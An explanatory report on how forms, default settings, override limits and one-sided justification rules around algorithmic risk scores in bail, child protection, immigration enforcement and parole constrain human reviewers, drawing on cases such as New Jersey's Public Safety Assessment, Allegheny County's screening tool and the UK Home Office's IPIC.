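# How standardised procedures around algorithmic risk scores narrow the discretion of human reviewers

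## What is standardised when a risk score enters a decision?

A risk score is a number or band, computed from recorded facts, that estimates how likely an outcome is or how great a need is. Courts use risk scores when deciding whether to jail a defendant before trial. Child protection agencies use them to sort families by the chance of further contact with the agency, and other public bodies use them in immigration detention, policing and the funding of care. In most of these settings, the formal decision belongs to an official (the reviewer), such as a judge, caseworker or police officer.

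Agencies defend the tools by pointing out that a human still makes the decision. In a public brochure, the New Jersey Courts call it a myth that an algorithm has replaced judges and say that a judge decides, "guided in part" by the tool's recommendation. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) found similar reassurance in all ten documents it examined on controversial American risk assessments. These documents present human discretion as a safeguard against mistaken or biased predictions.

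Discretion here means the reviewer's authority and practical ability to choose among outcomes. Reviewers may have more authority than they can easily use. For example, a judge may have full legal authority to release a defendant, while a form, a court rule and a duty to write reasons together make detention the easier order to sign. Procedural standardisation covers such arrangements, in which forms, protocols or software fix how officials assess a case and what follows from the result.

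### From the form to the appeal

Hassan Travis went through the whole sequence in New Jersey in 2017. The New Jersey Supreme Court dealt with his appeal and another man's together in *State v. Jonathan Mercedes* (2018), which describes each stage.

Travis faced charges of first-degree robbery and related offences after a shooting in Newark in which nobody was hurt. Pretrial services staff prepared a Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses nine factors, including age, pending charges, earlier convictions and missed court dates. It produces two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of failing to appear in court and one for the risk of new criminal activity. In written answers to the legislature in 2026, the New Jersey Judiciary reported that fewer than 12 percent of released defendants with the lowest score for new criminal activity faced a new charge before trial, against more than 61 percent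 of those with the highest. Travis had no convictions, pending charges or missed court dates, and he scored 1 on both scales.

A recommendation is the action that a tool or its rules attach to a score. New Jersey produces it with a second instrument, the Decision Making Framework, a matrix of fixed rules that combines the risk scores with the current charge. For certain charges, including first-degree robbery, carjacking and several weapons offences, the framework yields a recommendation against release regardless of the scores. Travis therefore came before the judge with the lowest possible risk scores and an official recommendation that he stay in jail.

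The prosecutor asked for detention and the judge ordered it, citing the violence of the offence, the forensic evidence, a motive to flee and, as a separate ground, the recommendation against release. A court rule then in force let judges treat such a recommendation as enough to overcome the statutory presumption of release, which applies to almost every defendant. The appeal court upheld the order and noted that the judge had followed the recommendation. Travis had pleaded guilty to a lesser robbery charge by the time the Supreme Court ruled, but the justices still rewrote the rule. A recommendation based only on the type of charge can no longer justify detention by itself, except for murder and crimes that carry a life sentence, where the statute presumes detention.

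It is unclear how much the recommendation influenced Travis's judge, since the judge gave six grounds and the Supreme Court declined to review the order. But the old wording suggested that the recommendation could be sufficient on its own, and the recommendation was based on the charge, not on any prediction about Travis.

The judge in the case of the other defendant, Jonathan Mercedes, departed from the recommendation. One of Mercedes's two PSAs showed scores of 5 and 6, largely because it counted a recent shooting charge as pending at the time of his alleged drug offence. The judge examined how the scores were produced, concluded that the recommendation would have been release without that entry, and ordered release under monitoring. The New Jersey Supreme Court agreed that the entry was a mistake, but it faulted the judge for treating two drug convictions as one and for giving little weight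 to nine missed court dates, and sent the case back. A reviewer who knows which input drove a score can therefore catch an error in that input, but can also introduce new errors.

In the first year of the reform, New Jersey's judges held 14,016 detention hearings and refused detention in 42.6 percent of them. But the court's figures do not separate defendants by recommendation, so they do not show how often judges departed from the recommendations (the override rate).

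### Between a prediction and a binding rule

A prediction differs from a recommendation, although people tend to call both "the algorithm". *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes a recommendation as the result of a normative mapping from predictions to actions, and many different recommendations fit the same predictions. A 12 percent chance of a new charge does not determine whether a court should hold or release someone. Somebody has to decide how much risk is too much and write that decision down as a cut-off, the score at which the recommended action changes.

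Albright arranges decision systems along a spectrum of four steps:

1. Officials receive no algorithmic information.
2. Officials receive a prediction only.
3. Officials receive a prediction and a recommendation.
4. A rule based on the algorithm dictates the outcome.

Discretion narrows between the second step and the fourth, though the steps overlap more than a numbered list suggests. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) points out that a bare score can work as an implicit recommendation, as when a doctor reads a high-risk result as advice to order a test. Albright's study of bail in Kentucky, where judges already had the risk levels before the state attached recommendations to them, suggests that explicit advice has an additional effect.

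A current child protection form shows the procedural detail between the third step and the fourth. NC DHHS's *SDM Risk Assessment* (2025) is the manual for a form that North Carolina caseworkers complete when they look into a report of abuse or neglect. The form has 12 scored items and two totals, one for neglect and one for abuse. Take a family with children aged one, three and six, one earlier assessment eight months ago and a new allegation of neglect. The earlier assessment, the new allegation, the third child and the child under two each add a point to the neglect total. If nothing else applies, the neglect total is 4, the top of the moderate band, and the abuse total is 1, also moderate. If the caseworker also ticks unsafe housing, the neglect total is 5 and the family is high-risk. An item the caseworker cannot find out about counts as 0, which for most items is the same as finding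 no problem.

The risk level then guides the decision whether to close the report or open a case for services. The scored level is the default, meaning that it takes effect unless the reviewer intervenes. An override is a reviewer's decision that departs from the recommendation, which on this form means changing the risk level. The caseworker may move the family one level up or down, but must give a reason and get a supervisor's written approval, and the manual reserves this power for exceptional cases. The form also contains four "policy overrides", one of which is the death of a child from abuse or neglect. Despite the name, these are fixed rules, and once the caseworker finds that one applies, the family goes to the high level regardless of the score.

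The third step is easily mistaken for the fourth. In a 2026 question, the legislature described an amendment to New Jersey's bail law as requiring pretrial staff to deny release to people accused of certain gun offences. The New Jersey Judiciary corrected this, explaining that the amendment requires staff to recommend against release. A judge still decides whether to detain the person, and only if the prosecutor asks for detention.

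### A habit of mind and a constraint

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output instead of checking it. *Using algorithmic decision tools in children's social care* (2019), a post by Thea Snow of the innovation foundation Nesta on the British government's Supporting Families blog, illustrates it with an invented social worker, Molly. Someone reports a child who has had bruises on her arms and legs for three weeks. An algorithmic tool rates the child low-risk, and Molly takes no further action despite her misgivings. As a remedy, the post proposes training in both the limits of the tool and the value of professional judgement.

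A procedural constraint limits a reviewer who distrusts the score as much as one who believes in it. Suppose Molly worked in North Carolina and was certain that a family with a low score belonged at the high level. Unless one of the four policy conditions applied, she could raise the family only one level, to moderate, and only with her supervisor's approval. Training her about the limits of algorithms would not allow her to raise it to high.

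Reviewers who follow a recommendation without checking it are hard to distinguish from those who are compelled to follow it, because both leave the same record. Incentives can also lead reviewers to follow recommendations. Albright argues that when a decision that matches official advice turns out badly, some of the blame goes to whoever designed the advice. A judge who follows a recommendation for that reason may have checked it carefully and be under no compulsion.

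### Why agencies standardise

The case for fixed procedures starts from how officials use their discretion. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, acknowledges that advisers can have good reason to depart from an algorithm when they have rich, up-to-date information about the person, but notes that people often misjudge when to do so. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes research from Virginia, where judges varied widely in whether and how they followed a risk instrument, and sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same score. Legislatures had long before tried to structure judges' decisions through sentencing guidelines, which Albright treats as a simpler version of today's recommendations.

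Child protection agencies also have to manage large differences in their staff's experience and training. The Queensland Government says its structured tools aim for "consistent, accurate and timely decisions". In England and Wales, public inquiries into child abuse tragedies added to the pressure to standardise, and *Risk, Instrumentalism and the Humane Project in Social Work* (Broadhurst, Hall and colleagues, 2010) traces what followed. In 1988 the Department of Health issued a guide to comprehensive assessment, known as the Orange Book, and in 2000 replaced it with a national framework of standard domains, questions and templates. Software called the Integrated Children's System later incorporated the framework and added set workflows, while inspections enforced statutory deadlines, so the state now fixed the order and timing of the work as well as its questions.

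These forms mostly organised a social worker's judgement and did not compute a score, but they too could hinder it. During fieldwork in five local authorities, a student social worker told Broadhurst and colleagues that the system printed some statements about the child in bold, such as that the child regularly wet the bed, even when they were untrue. The parents then read them. The researchers criticise central government more broadly for tending to treat each failure as a procedural error and respond with more procedure.

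Agencies can also appeal to a long record of research on prediction. *Violence risk assessment as a medical intervention* explains that an actuarial method combines measurable facts by fixed, explicit rules, much as an insurer does, whereas unstructured clinical judgement is a professional's opinion without a set format. In a 1954 book, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed twenty studies that compared the two approaches on outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations, and found that the statistical methods consistently did better. Clinicians received the book with hostility, according to *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*, but later research has largely supported its findings. *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Risk Assessment Tools in Child Health* cites a review of 136 studies by Grove and Meehl, who concluded that the vast majority favoured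 actuarial methods.

*The development and validation of the Youth Actuarial Care Needs Assessment Tool* reports that research shows actuarial methods perform as well as or better than clinical judgement, sometimes substantially better. It also notes longstanding objections that such tools are rigid, miss individual differences and may not generalise to new populations. One response was structured clinical judgement, which combines established risk factors with the professional's own assessment. Several meta-analyses have found it comparable to actuarial instruments in predicting violence. *Betting Against the Odds*, on the assessment of convicted adults, describes the override as a product of the long debate over human and statistical prediction.

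An agency should be careful about how much it infers from this record. Broadhurst and colleagues accept that actuarial tools have some success in predicting reoffending, which researchers can define and measure, but doubt that this success extends to child maltreatment, which researchers often cannot define and measure. A more basic limit is that the research compares predictions, so an agency cannot learn from it where to put a cut-off or how hard to make it for a caseworker to depart from the result.

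Saving money and avoiding blame are also reasons to standardise. A majority of the committee that drafted New Jersey's court rules wanted to widen the list of crimes with a presumption of detention, to save court resources and avoid lengthy hearings. It had no power to change the statute, so it proposed the rule that later counted against Travis. McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?* that if a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake, but nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done. An official who may have to answer for a mistaken release has good reason to want a completed form and a supervisor's signature on file.

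### Checklists, regression scores and machine learning

Many of the instruments called algorithms are simple. North Carolina's form is a scored checklist based on research on past cases, and a caseworker can add up the points by hand. The PSA also adds up whole-number weights. Its developers derived the weights from 750,000 observations using regression, a statistical method that estimates how strongly each factor is associated with an outcome. COMPAS, a commercial tool from Northpointe, has hundreds of inputs, and Albright classes it as a black-box machine-learning model, meaning that outsiders cannot inspect how it works.

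The kind of model may matter less to the person whose case is being decided than the rules around it. The recommendation against Travis came from a non-statistical list of charges, which would have taken precedence over a low COMPAS score just as easily. A more complex model also doesn't necessarily leave reviewers less discretion. In guidance quoted in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Northpointe advises agencies to encourage staff to override the computed risk when their judgement calls for it, while North Carolina's hand-scored form reserves overrides for exceptional cases.

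The kind of model affects how easily a reviewer can check the score. The PSA has only nine factors, so Mercedes's judge could exclude the pending charge and work out what the recommendation would have been without it. If the score had come from a model with hundreds of inputs that he could not inspect, he might have doubted it, but he could hardly have recalculated it from the bench.

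## Which rules turn a recommendation into a default?

A reviewer who finds that a score is wrong must still follow the agency's procedure to get a different outcome. How hard that is depends on the agency's rules for using the tool, most of which it can change without changing the model. Some rules specify an action for a given score. Others make it harder to choose a different action, or leave the reviewer too little time to see that one is needed.

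### How each device acts on the reviewer

Reviewers using a matrix such as New Jersey's Decision Making Framework start from its recommendation and look for a reason to depart from it. A matrix alone creates only a weak default, because judges still have to sign an order whether or not they follow the recommendation.

Mandatory action above a cut-off score creates a stronger default, because the score triggers the action without anyone choosing it. However, some agencies call a rule "mandatory" even when a supervisor may set it aside. Software can have a similar effect by pre-filling the recommended decision, so that a reviewer who runs out of time produces the same result as one who agrees with it.

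Some rules limit the size or direction of an override. Under a one-level limit like North Carolina's, a caseworker with overwhelming evidence can't change the risk level any more than one with a modest doubt. An agency can also forbid overrides altogether. Other rules restrict the grounds for an override to a closed list. A reviewer can't override the score for a reason that isn't on the list, however good the reason is or how well she documents it.

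If a supervisor must approve any departure from the recommendation, two people have to agree to it, and the person who judges the reviewer's work learns of the disagreement. Agencies have good reason to require approval, because a second opinion can stop a careless override. Requiring written reasons adds to the reviewer's work, especially when the reviewer must explain rejecting a recommendation but not accepting it, as with the British Home Office's IPIC tool for immigration cases.

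When an agency monitors override rates, a caseworker's earlier overrides can affect later decisions. A caseworker who has departed from the tool four times this month may hesitate to do so a fifth time, even if the reasons are just as strong. Reporting the rate for each reviewer puts more pressure on individuals than reporting one rate for the whole office.

Many forms also have room for free text that the calculation ignores. If a caseworker describes something important there, the score stays the same, and her evidence can change the outcome only through an override, which takes extra work. Time pressure makes each step of an override harder, and it can also keep a reviewer from reading the part of the file that would have shown the score to be wrong.

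### South Australia's one-way override

South Australia's form is a scored checklist from the same Structured Decision Making family as North Carolina's. Under the Department for Child Protection's *Initial Risk Assessment for Abuse and Neglect Policy and Procedures Manual* (2021), a caseworker completes 17 items at the end of an investigation and adds up separate totals for neglect and abuse. A total of 1 or less is low risk, 2 to 4 is moderate and 5 or more is high. The family's risk level is the higher of the two.

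In a hypothetical case, a mother is raising three children alone, the youngest aged four. The department accepted two earlier reports of neglect for a response, and now there is a third. Together, the earlier reports add one point to the neglect total and one to the abuse total, even if nobody investigated or confirmed them. The new report and the single caregiver each add a point for neglect, and the third child adds a point to both totals. If nothing else applies, the family scores 4 for neglect and 2 for abuse. This puts the family at moderate risk, and the recommendation is to close the case unless a safety issue remains unresolved.

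Now suppose that a former partner once assaulted and injured the mother. Past family violence counts even when the caregiver was the victim, and adds a point to both totals. The neglect total rises to 5, the family becomes high-risk, and the recommendation is now to keep the case open, with three face-to-face visits a month.

A caseworker may think that the old assault reveals little about how this mother looks after her children today. She still can't lower the level. A discretionary override can only raise it, by a single level, and it needs a stated reason and a supervisor's approval. Four conditions also force the level to high whatever the totals are:

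- sexual abuse where the perpetrator may still have access to the child
- a non-accidental injury to a child under three
- a severe non-accidental injury to a child of any age
- the death of a child, now or in the past, because of something a parent or caregiver did or failed to do.

The caseworker's only other option is to leave the risk level at high and propose closing the case anyway. The manual permits this for some families if the risk level comes only from historical factors and the caregivers have no current problem that the form assesses, such as drug use or family violence. A manager must approve the closure. The mother in the example has no such problem, but three of her five neglect points come from the new report, the number of children and her being a single parent. On a strict reading, her risk level isn't purely historical, so her case doesn't qualify.

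The upward override also has limited effect. If a caseworker fears for a family that scores low, she can raise the risk level to moderate, but the recommendation at both levels is to close the case. The override would increase visits from one a month to two if the case stayed open, but it gives her no grounds for keeping it open. To do that, she has to depart from the recommendation and record why. She doesn't need a manager's approval, whereas closing a high-risk case does require it, so the procedure favours keeping families under supervision.

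There is a reasonable case for making it easier to raise the risk level than to lower it. In South Australia, as in North Carolina, unknown items score 0, and unknown earlier reports count as no reports, so gaps in the file tend to lower the totals. A caseworker who suspects more than she can establish needs a way to raise the level. But a caseworker who notices that the form has exaggerated a risk has a harder time correcting it. The form also includes questions that don't count towards the score, such as whether the family is socially isolated, so having plenty of support doesn't currently lower a family's score. The South Australia Department for Child Protection collects the answers to test possible risk factors for a later version.

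In December 2025, the South Australia Department for Child Protection still listed the manual in its *Policy documents*, but warned that a continuing review could leave the list out of date. Its priorities for 2025–26 also included preparing for a new child safety law, passed in 2025, so the form may change.

### Allegheny County's pre-set decision

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the default operates earlier, when call screeners decide whether to investigate a report of possible maltreatment. State law requires the county to investigate certain abuse allegations. The county may dismiss the remaining reports, which mostly allege neglect, and screeners use the Allegheny Family Screening Tool for these. The tool gives a score from 1 to 20 for the likelihood that a court will remove a child from home within two years.

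The tool is a statistical model that its developers trained on county records, and nobody could work out its score by hand. The second version used LASSO regression, a method that drops weak predictors, and kept 126 of 451 variables (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*).

The first version of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, introduced in August 2016, marked the highest-scoring reports for automatic investigation, or "auto screen-in". According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), the mark did not require an investigation and only implied that investigation was the default. From December 2016 to November 2018, staff followed it in 61 percent of marked reports. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) reports a lower rate of departure, citing an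 early study by Chouldechova and colleagues in which supervisors overrode about a quarter of the decisions the county calls "mandatory". The two counts may differ in period or in what they include, but both show that the rule was far from mandatory in practice.

The first model did not use the allegation itself, which was probably one source of disagreement. Screeners had often relied heavily on what the caller described. If a report was marked but the caller's account was reassuring, they could now act on that account only by going against the default. The second version, introduced in November 2018, included the allegations as predictors.

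Under the tightened procedure, if the score is above 17 and a child of 16 or younger is involved, the software replaces the number with the words "High-Risk Protocol" and sets the default decision to "investigate". A supervisor who wants to dismiss the report must override the default and justify the override in writing. Vaithianathan and colleagues call this a "nudge", a term from behavioural economics for steering people without forbidding the alternative. Because the number is hidden, the screener cannot tell a report that scored 18 from one that scored 20.

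A report's score is the highest score of any child on it. The developers scaled the scores so that 18 to 20 would cover the top 15 percent of children's entries, but 24 percent of reports met the high-risk rule. Taking the maximum probably explains much of this difference, because one high-scoring child is enough to bring a whole household under the rule.

A second protocol sets the decision to dismissal by default for low scores, and the county later extended it without changing the model. At first it applied to reports with scores below 11 where every child was at least 12, which made up 4 percent of reports. In October 2019 the county widened it to scores of up to 12 where every child was at least seven. Before the change, a report with a score of 11 about children aged eight and ten reached the screener without a recommendation. Afterwards, the software would have set the decision to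 dismissal.

The sources differ on who can override this second default. According to *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023), a supervisor has to do it. According to the working paper *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2023), screeners can investigate a low-risk report without approval.

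In April 2024 the county still described both protocols as setting the decision in advance, although it gave the age condition for the high-risk rule as under 16, not 16 or younger. It added that supervisors regularly override these preset decisions. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, presents the tool as a support for professional judgement and omits the fact that the software fills in some decisions by default.

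The best evidence that the default matters is a comparison of reports on either side of the cut-off. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince compared the period before any tool was in use with the 17 months from late October 2019. For children in the high-risk group, the share whose reports led to an investigation rose from 50.8 to 81.9 percent. The share barely changed, from 51.9 to 52.9 percent, for children in the next group down, whose scores appeared as "high" on the screen but triggered no default. After they adjusted for differences between the periods, the increase in the first group was still about 21 percentage points, and there was no clear change in the second.

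This evidence is suggestive but not experimental. The high-risk group had higher scores as well as a default, and Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince warn that they cannot fully separate the tool's effects from those of other policy changes or COVID-19. Staff still dismissed 18 percent of the high-risk group, so the default left supervisors some discretion.

A good argument for the rule is that the racial gap in investigations nearly disappeared in the high-risk group. Before the tool was introduced, the county investigated 58.7 percent of Black children and 51.6 percent of white children in this group, on the adjusted figures. Afterwards the rates were 77.6 and 78.3 percent. Investigations rose for both groups but faster for white children, so high-risk families received more equal treatment but also more intrusion. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in the journal version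 of the working paper, also found that the reduction in racial disparities was concentrated among high-risk reports and that these disparities varied less between workers. Two of the three built the tool under contract to the county, as they disclosed in the earlier version, but Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's separate evaluation is consistent with their finding for the high-risk group.

Screeners work under time pressure, which accounts for much of the influence a pre-set decision has on them. The office makes more than 80 screening decisions a day. Screeners can open all the records the model uses, but Rittenhouse and colleagues note that screeners may not have time to read them in detail. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services summarises interviews by Kawakami and colleagues (2022) in which some screeners felt pressure to follow the tool, and some were reluctant to do the extra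 work that disagreeing with it required.

### When is an override worth the trouble?

That reluctance can be rational. A simple model, devised for this report and not taken from any study, illustrates when. Let q be the probability the reviewer assigns to the recommendation being wrong. L is her personal loss if she follows the recommendation and it proves wrong, M is her personal loss if she overrides it and the override proves wrong, and c is the burden of overriding in time, paperwork and friction with a supervisor.

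If she follows the recommendation, her expected loss is qL. If she overrides it, she pays c for certain and risks M in the event that the recommendation was right, so her expected loss is (1 − q)M + c. Overriding is the better choice for her only if qL is greater than (1 − q)M + c, which rearranges to:

q > (M + c) / (L + M)

| Situation | L | M | c | She overrides only if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
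| Overriding costs nothing | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Overriding takes a form and an approval | 10 | 10 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Following also gives cover | 5 | 10 | 2 | 0.8 |
| The cost equals the loss from following | 5 | 10 | 5 | 1.0, so never |

In the first row, the reviewer does what she thinks is more likely to be right. The second row is roughly what an agency hopes for when it asks for a reason and a signature for each override. The reviewer no longer overrides when she is only 50 to 60 percent sure. If her beliefs are reliable, those overrides were the most likely to be mistaken.

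The third row is more troubling. The cover from blame that Albright describes has lowered L, so a reviewer who is 75 percent sure that the recommendation is wrong now follows it anyway. Once c is at least as large as L, she does not override the recommendation even when she is certain that it is wrong.

Having to give reasons, get approval or work under time pressure raises c. Monitoring can also raise c, or it can raise M if managers treat a failed override as worse than a failed recommendation. A ban on lowering the risk level, as in South Australia, has the same effect as a c so high that no degree of certainty could justify lowering it.

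The same paperwork can also make a recommendation to investigate a very firm default and a recommendation to dismiss a weak one. Suppose a call screener would lose 4 if the county investigated a harmless family and 20 if it dismissed a report about a child who later came to serious harm. With c at 2, she overrides a recommendation to investigate only if she thinks the chance that it is wrong is above 92 percent, but she overrides a recommendation to dismiss if she thinks that chance is above 25 percent. An agency that wants fewer needless investigations may therefore have to make dismissal easier to justify.

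The model counts only the reviewer's own losses, but many professionals feel a duty to the child or defendant and will accept trouble for themselves to avoid a wrong outcome. It also assumes that she forms a belief about each case. A reviewer who follows the recommendation out of habit never estimates q, so making overrides less burdensome would do little to change her decisions. Even a conscientious reviewer may have a poor sense of how often she is right. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, Allegheny's call screeners did not normally learn what happened to the families they had screened, so they had little chance to find out which of their doubts were worth acting on.

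## What happens when only disagreement has to be explained?

A one-sided justification rule requires reviewers to give reasons only when they reject a recommendation. Britain's Home Office applies one in Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), a tool its staff use in immigration enforcement.

### How a caseworker uses IPIC

The campaign group Privacy International spent a year filing freedom of information requests about IPIC and eventually complained to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection and freedom of information. The Home Office then released partly redacted training materials. The ICO's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024), a ruling on one request for these documents, includes the Home Office's own account of the tool.

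IPIC runs on fixed "business rules", and the Home Office says it is not trained, so it isn't machine learning. Each rule includes or excludes cases that meet certain conditions and recommends the next immigration action for staff to consider. Managers can narrow the pool to suit their priorities, and the software ranks the remaining cases by priority.

A caseworker either accepts IPIC's recommendation as appropriate or rejects it. Privacy International reported in *Automating the hostile environment*, based on training materials, that caseworkers have to explain a rejection but not an acceptance. For example, IPIC might recommend approaching a woman about leaving the country voluntarily when the caseworker knows of a recent medical report that makes this unsuitable. The caseworker would have to explain rejecting the recommendation, but could accept it without giving a reason.

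The Home Office told the ICO that after accepting a recommendation, staff must still add the action to the main casework systems before anything happens. Caseworkers therefore have some work to do either way, writing an explanation if they reject the recommendation or making a separate entry if they accept it. Privacy International assumes that accepting is much less work. That is plausible if the entry takes a few clicks and the explanation takes thought, but neither the Home Office nor Privacy International has published timings.

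Staff can also change a rejected recommendation in IPIC for longer than an accepted one. Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* lists this, along with the one-sided explanation, among the "design nudges" that discourage scrutiny. In the hypothetical case, if the caseworker accepted the recommendation and read the medical report some time later, she might no longer be able to change her answer. The difference may have an innocent reason, since an accepted recommendation can lead to action in another system, and reopening it there could cause confusion. But it still gives staff less time to correct the kind of mistake that exposes someone to enforcement.

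### What the manuals cannot settle

The manuals document the procedure well but are weak evidence of how staff behave. Privacy International asks what would stop officials facing demanding targets and backlogs from rubber-stamping recommendations. The worry is reasonable, but it is inferred from the procedure's design, and nothing in the published extracts shows officials accepting recommendations they believed to be wrong.

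The Home Office replies that it encourages staff to reject any recommendation they consider inappropriate, that the user guides make this clear, and that it has no targets for acceptances or rejections. But an office without such targets can still expect staff to clear a certain number of cases a day, and a caseworker who is behind would then have a reason to choose whichever answer is quicker.

An acceptance rate would help, but the Home Office gave the ICO none, and Privacy International doesn't report one in its account of the complaint. A very high rate would still be ambiguous, because the rules might select suitable cases. It would be more informative to know whether acceptances rose when the office was busy, or whether explanations for rejections repeatedly pointed to the same faulty rule.

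That second use is the best argument for asking about rejections only. The Home Office said it checks its data and rules once a year, using a random sample, in its first reply to the person who requested the documents, which the ICO quotes in its ruling. A caseworker who writes "this woman has a pending medical claim" gives the people who maintain the rules something to act on much sooner. If every acceptance needed a paragraph too, the useful explanations could get lost among thousands of routine ones. This argument holds only if somebody reads the explanations, and the Home Office didn't mention anyone doing so in its account to the ICO.

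The Home Office and Privacy International also disagree about what IPIC recommends. The Home Office denies that business rules apply to decisions on applications for leave to remain, removal directions, immigration bail or bail conditions. It says IPIC only suggests which case a caseworker should work on next. Privacy International found references in the training materials to EU Settlement Scheme cases, bail conditions and "returns", meaning deportations. The ICO sided with the Home Office on the wording of the guides.

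Both descriptions could be accurate, because a tool can pick the person whose removal an official considers and still leave the final decision to her. But the Home Office's narrower description, that IPIC only sets priorities, does not fit easily with its own explanation that accepting a recommendation means the immigration action is appropriate. A caseworker needs much less evidence to agree that a file deserves attention than to agree that the action is appropriate.

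The person concerned is poorly placed to correct the file. Schwarzmann, a lawyer who represents migrants, writes in her report *The Computer Says So* (2024) that none of her clients had received notice that such a tool was involved, even as Home Office policies referred to these tools more often. A migrant who doesn't know that a recommendation exists won't know to send the document that would give the caseworker grounds to reject it. The caseworker then has to explain any disagreement with whatever evidence they happen to find.

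### The complaint and the tagging tool

On 18 August 2025 Privacy International filed a complaint with the ICO about IPIC and the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool (EMRT). Officials use the EMRT in quarterly reviews of people who must wear a GPS ankle tag as a condition of immigration bail. It recommends either keeping the tag or moving the person to a device that is not fitted to the body. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reports that people with the unfitted device must submit biometric information several times a day.

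The tool also produces an automated "harm score", which sets the minimum period on the ankle tag. Privacy International's complaint here is less about paperwork than about the reviewer's limited choices. It says the reviewer can only accept or reject the recommendation, while the harm score determines how long the person stays on each device. The group argues that this part of the process has no meaningful human involvement and so amounts to a decision made solely by a machine. Whether that is legally correct depends on more than the presence of an official.

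Privacy International says it also uncovered an unpublished policy that seems to treat any period when a tag is out of contact as a breach of bail. If so, a flat battery could count against someone in the EMRT's assessment of compliance. A reviewer who saw a recommendation to continue tagging would have no reason to reject it unless she knew about the battery. Asking her to explain an acceptance might prompt her to look, but that would help only if the record let her tell a flat battery from an attempt to avoid monitoring.

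Staff used the EMRT for more than 1,700 reviews over 80 days in 2023, or about 21 a day, according to Home Office figures cited by Computer Weekly. That figure doesn't show how many recommendations they accepted. The published evidence that reviewers must give written reasons only when they disagree concerns IPIC, and it doesn't establish that the EMRT has the same requirement.

Privacy International wants the ICO to order the Home Office to stop processing personal data with both tools, or at least to make the processing lawful. Computer Weekly reported that the ICO was investigating the claims, but didn't report a finding. The group has some reason for optimism, because an earlier complaint led the ICO to give the Home Office a formal warning over GPS tagging.

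The ICO's 2024 ruling decided only whether the Home Office could keep parts of the documents secret. The ICO agreed that publishing them would be likely to help people evade immigration controls, and said the requester's data protection arguments were not directly relevant to that question. The Home Office can cite the ruling because it accepted that IPIC is not an automated decision-making tool and involves no profiling. But the ICO did not examine how carefully caseworkers review recommendations, so the ruling shouldn't be read as clearing the tool under data protection law.

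### New York's rule for parole refusals

Requiring reasons only for disagreement can also protect the person being assessed. New York's parole board must consider risk and needs scores when it decides whether to release a prisoner, and it uses the commercial tool COMPAS to produce them. Since 2017, section 8002.2 of the state's parole regulations has set extra requirements for refusals that depart from those scores. The board must name the scale it departed from and give a reason specific to the prisoner.

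Suppose a man of 62 has served thirty years for murder and scores low on every scale. If the board refuses to release him because it thinks he is likely to commit another violent crime, it has to identify the scale on which he scored low for violence and explain why it disagrees. The regulation requires no such explanation if the board releases him, or if it releases a prisoner with high scores.

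Like IPIC's rule, the parole rule requires reviewers to explain disagreement with the tool, but the two rules benefit different people when a reviewer gives way. IPIC recommends enforcement work, so a caseworker who wants to avoid writing an explanation will tend to let the work go ahead, whereas a parole board that wants to avoid explaining a departure from low scores will tend to release the prisoner. An agency therefore needs to consider which mistakes its paperwork discourages, as well as how much paperwork there is.

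New York's protection doesn't help a prisoner whose scores are wrongly high, because refusing parole would be consistent with those scores. The board must still give reasons for a refusal, but it doesn't have to justify relying on the mistaken scores.

A larger difficulty is deciding what counts as a departure. New York's parole statute requires the board to consider the risk of reoffending, but also whether release would so "deprecate the seriousness" of the crime as to undermine respect for the law. A low risk score does not measure the seriousness of a murder thirty years ago. The board can accept that the man of 62 is unlikely to reoffend, refuse him because of his crime, and maintain that it has not departed from any score. Trial judges have annulled some refusals because the board left a departure unexplained, but a board that words its decision this way can argue that there was no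 departure to explain. The duty to explain therefore constrains refusals based on risk much more than refusals based on punishment, though both keep the prisoner in prison.

A simpler approach ties the safeguard to the outcome, whatever the tool recommends. According to Schwarzmann, Canada's immigration department bars tools that automate refusals. Under such a rule, nobody has to work out whether an official departed from a score. But the rule doesn't ensure that an official who signs a refusal has thought about it, so the problem that Privacy International raises about IPIC remains.

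### Why doctors explain themselves and override anyway

Drug alerts in medicine are a good test of the claim that having to give reasons makes people defer. When a doctor orders a drug electronically, the software can check it against the patient's allergies, kidney function and other medicines, and show an alert if it finds a conflict. The doctor must often select or type a reason to go ahead, but usually doesn't need one to cancel the order.

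Having to explain disagreement is not enough to make people defer, since doctors in many hospitals override most alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly and colleagues, 2020), a systematic review of 23 studies, reported override rates from about 46 to 96 percent. The share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from under a third to all of them, so the high override rates reflect both sound judgement and missed warnings.

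These figures show that people don't always follow a machine when disagreeing with it requires a sentence of explanation. Asking for a reason may still have an effect, because doctors might override even more alerts if they didn't have to give one.

The order of events probably explains much of the contrast with IPIC. A doctor has already chosen a drug when the alert appears, and overriding it lets her carry on with her plan. If she complies, she has to find another drug and perhaps speak to the patient or a colleague again. An IPIC caseworker sees the recommendation before she has made a decision, so she may have no plan of her own to defend. In terms of the threshold model, following an alert also takes effort, and it can take more than explaining the override.

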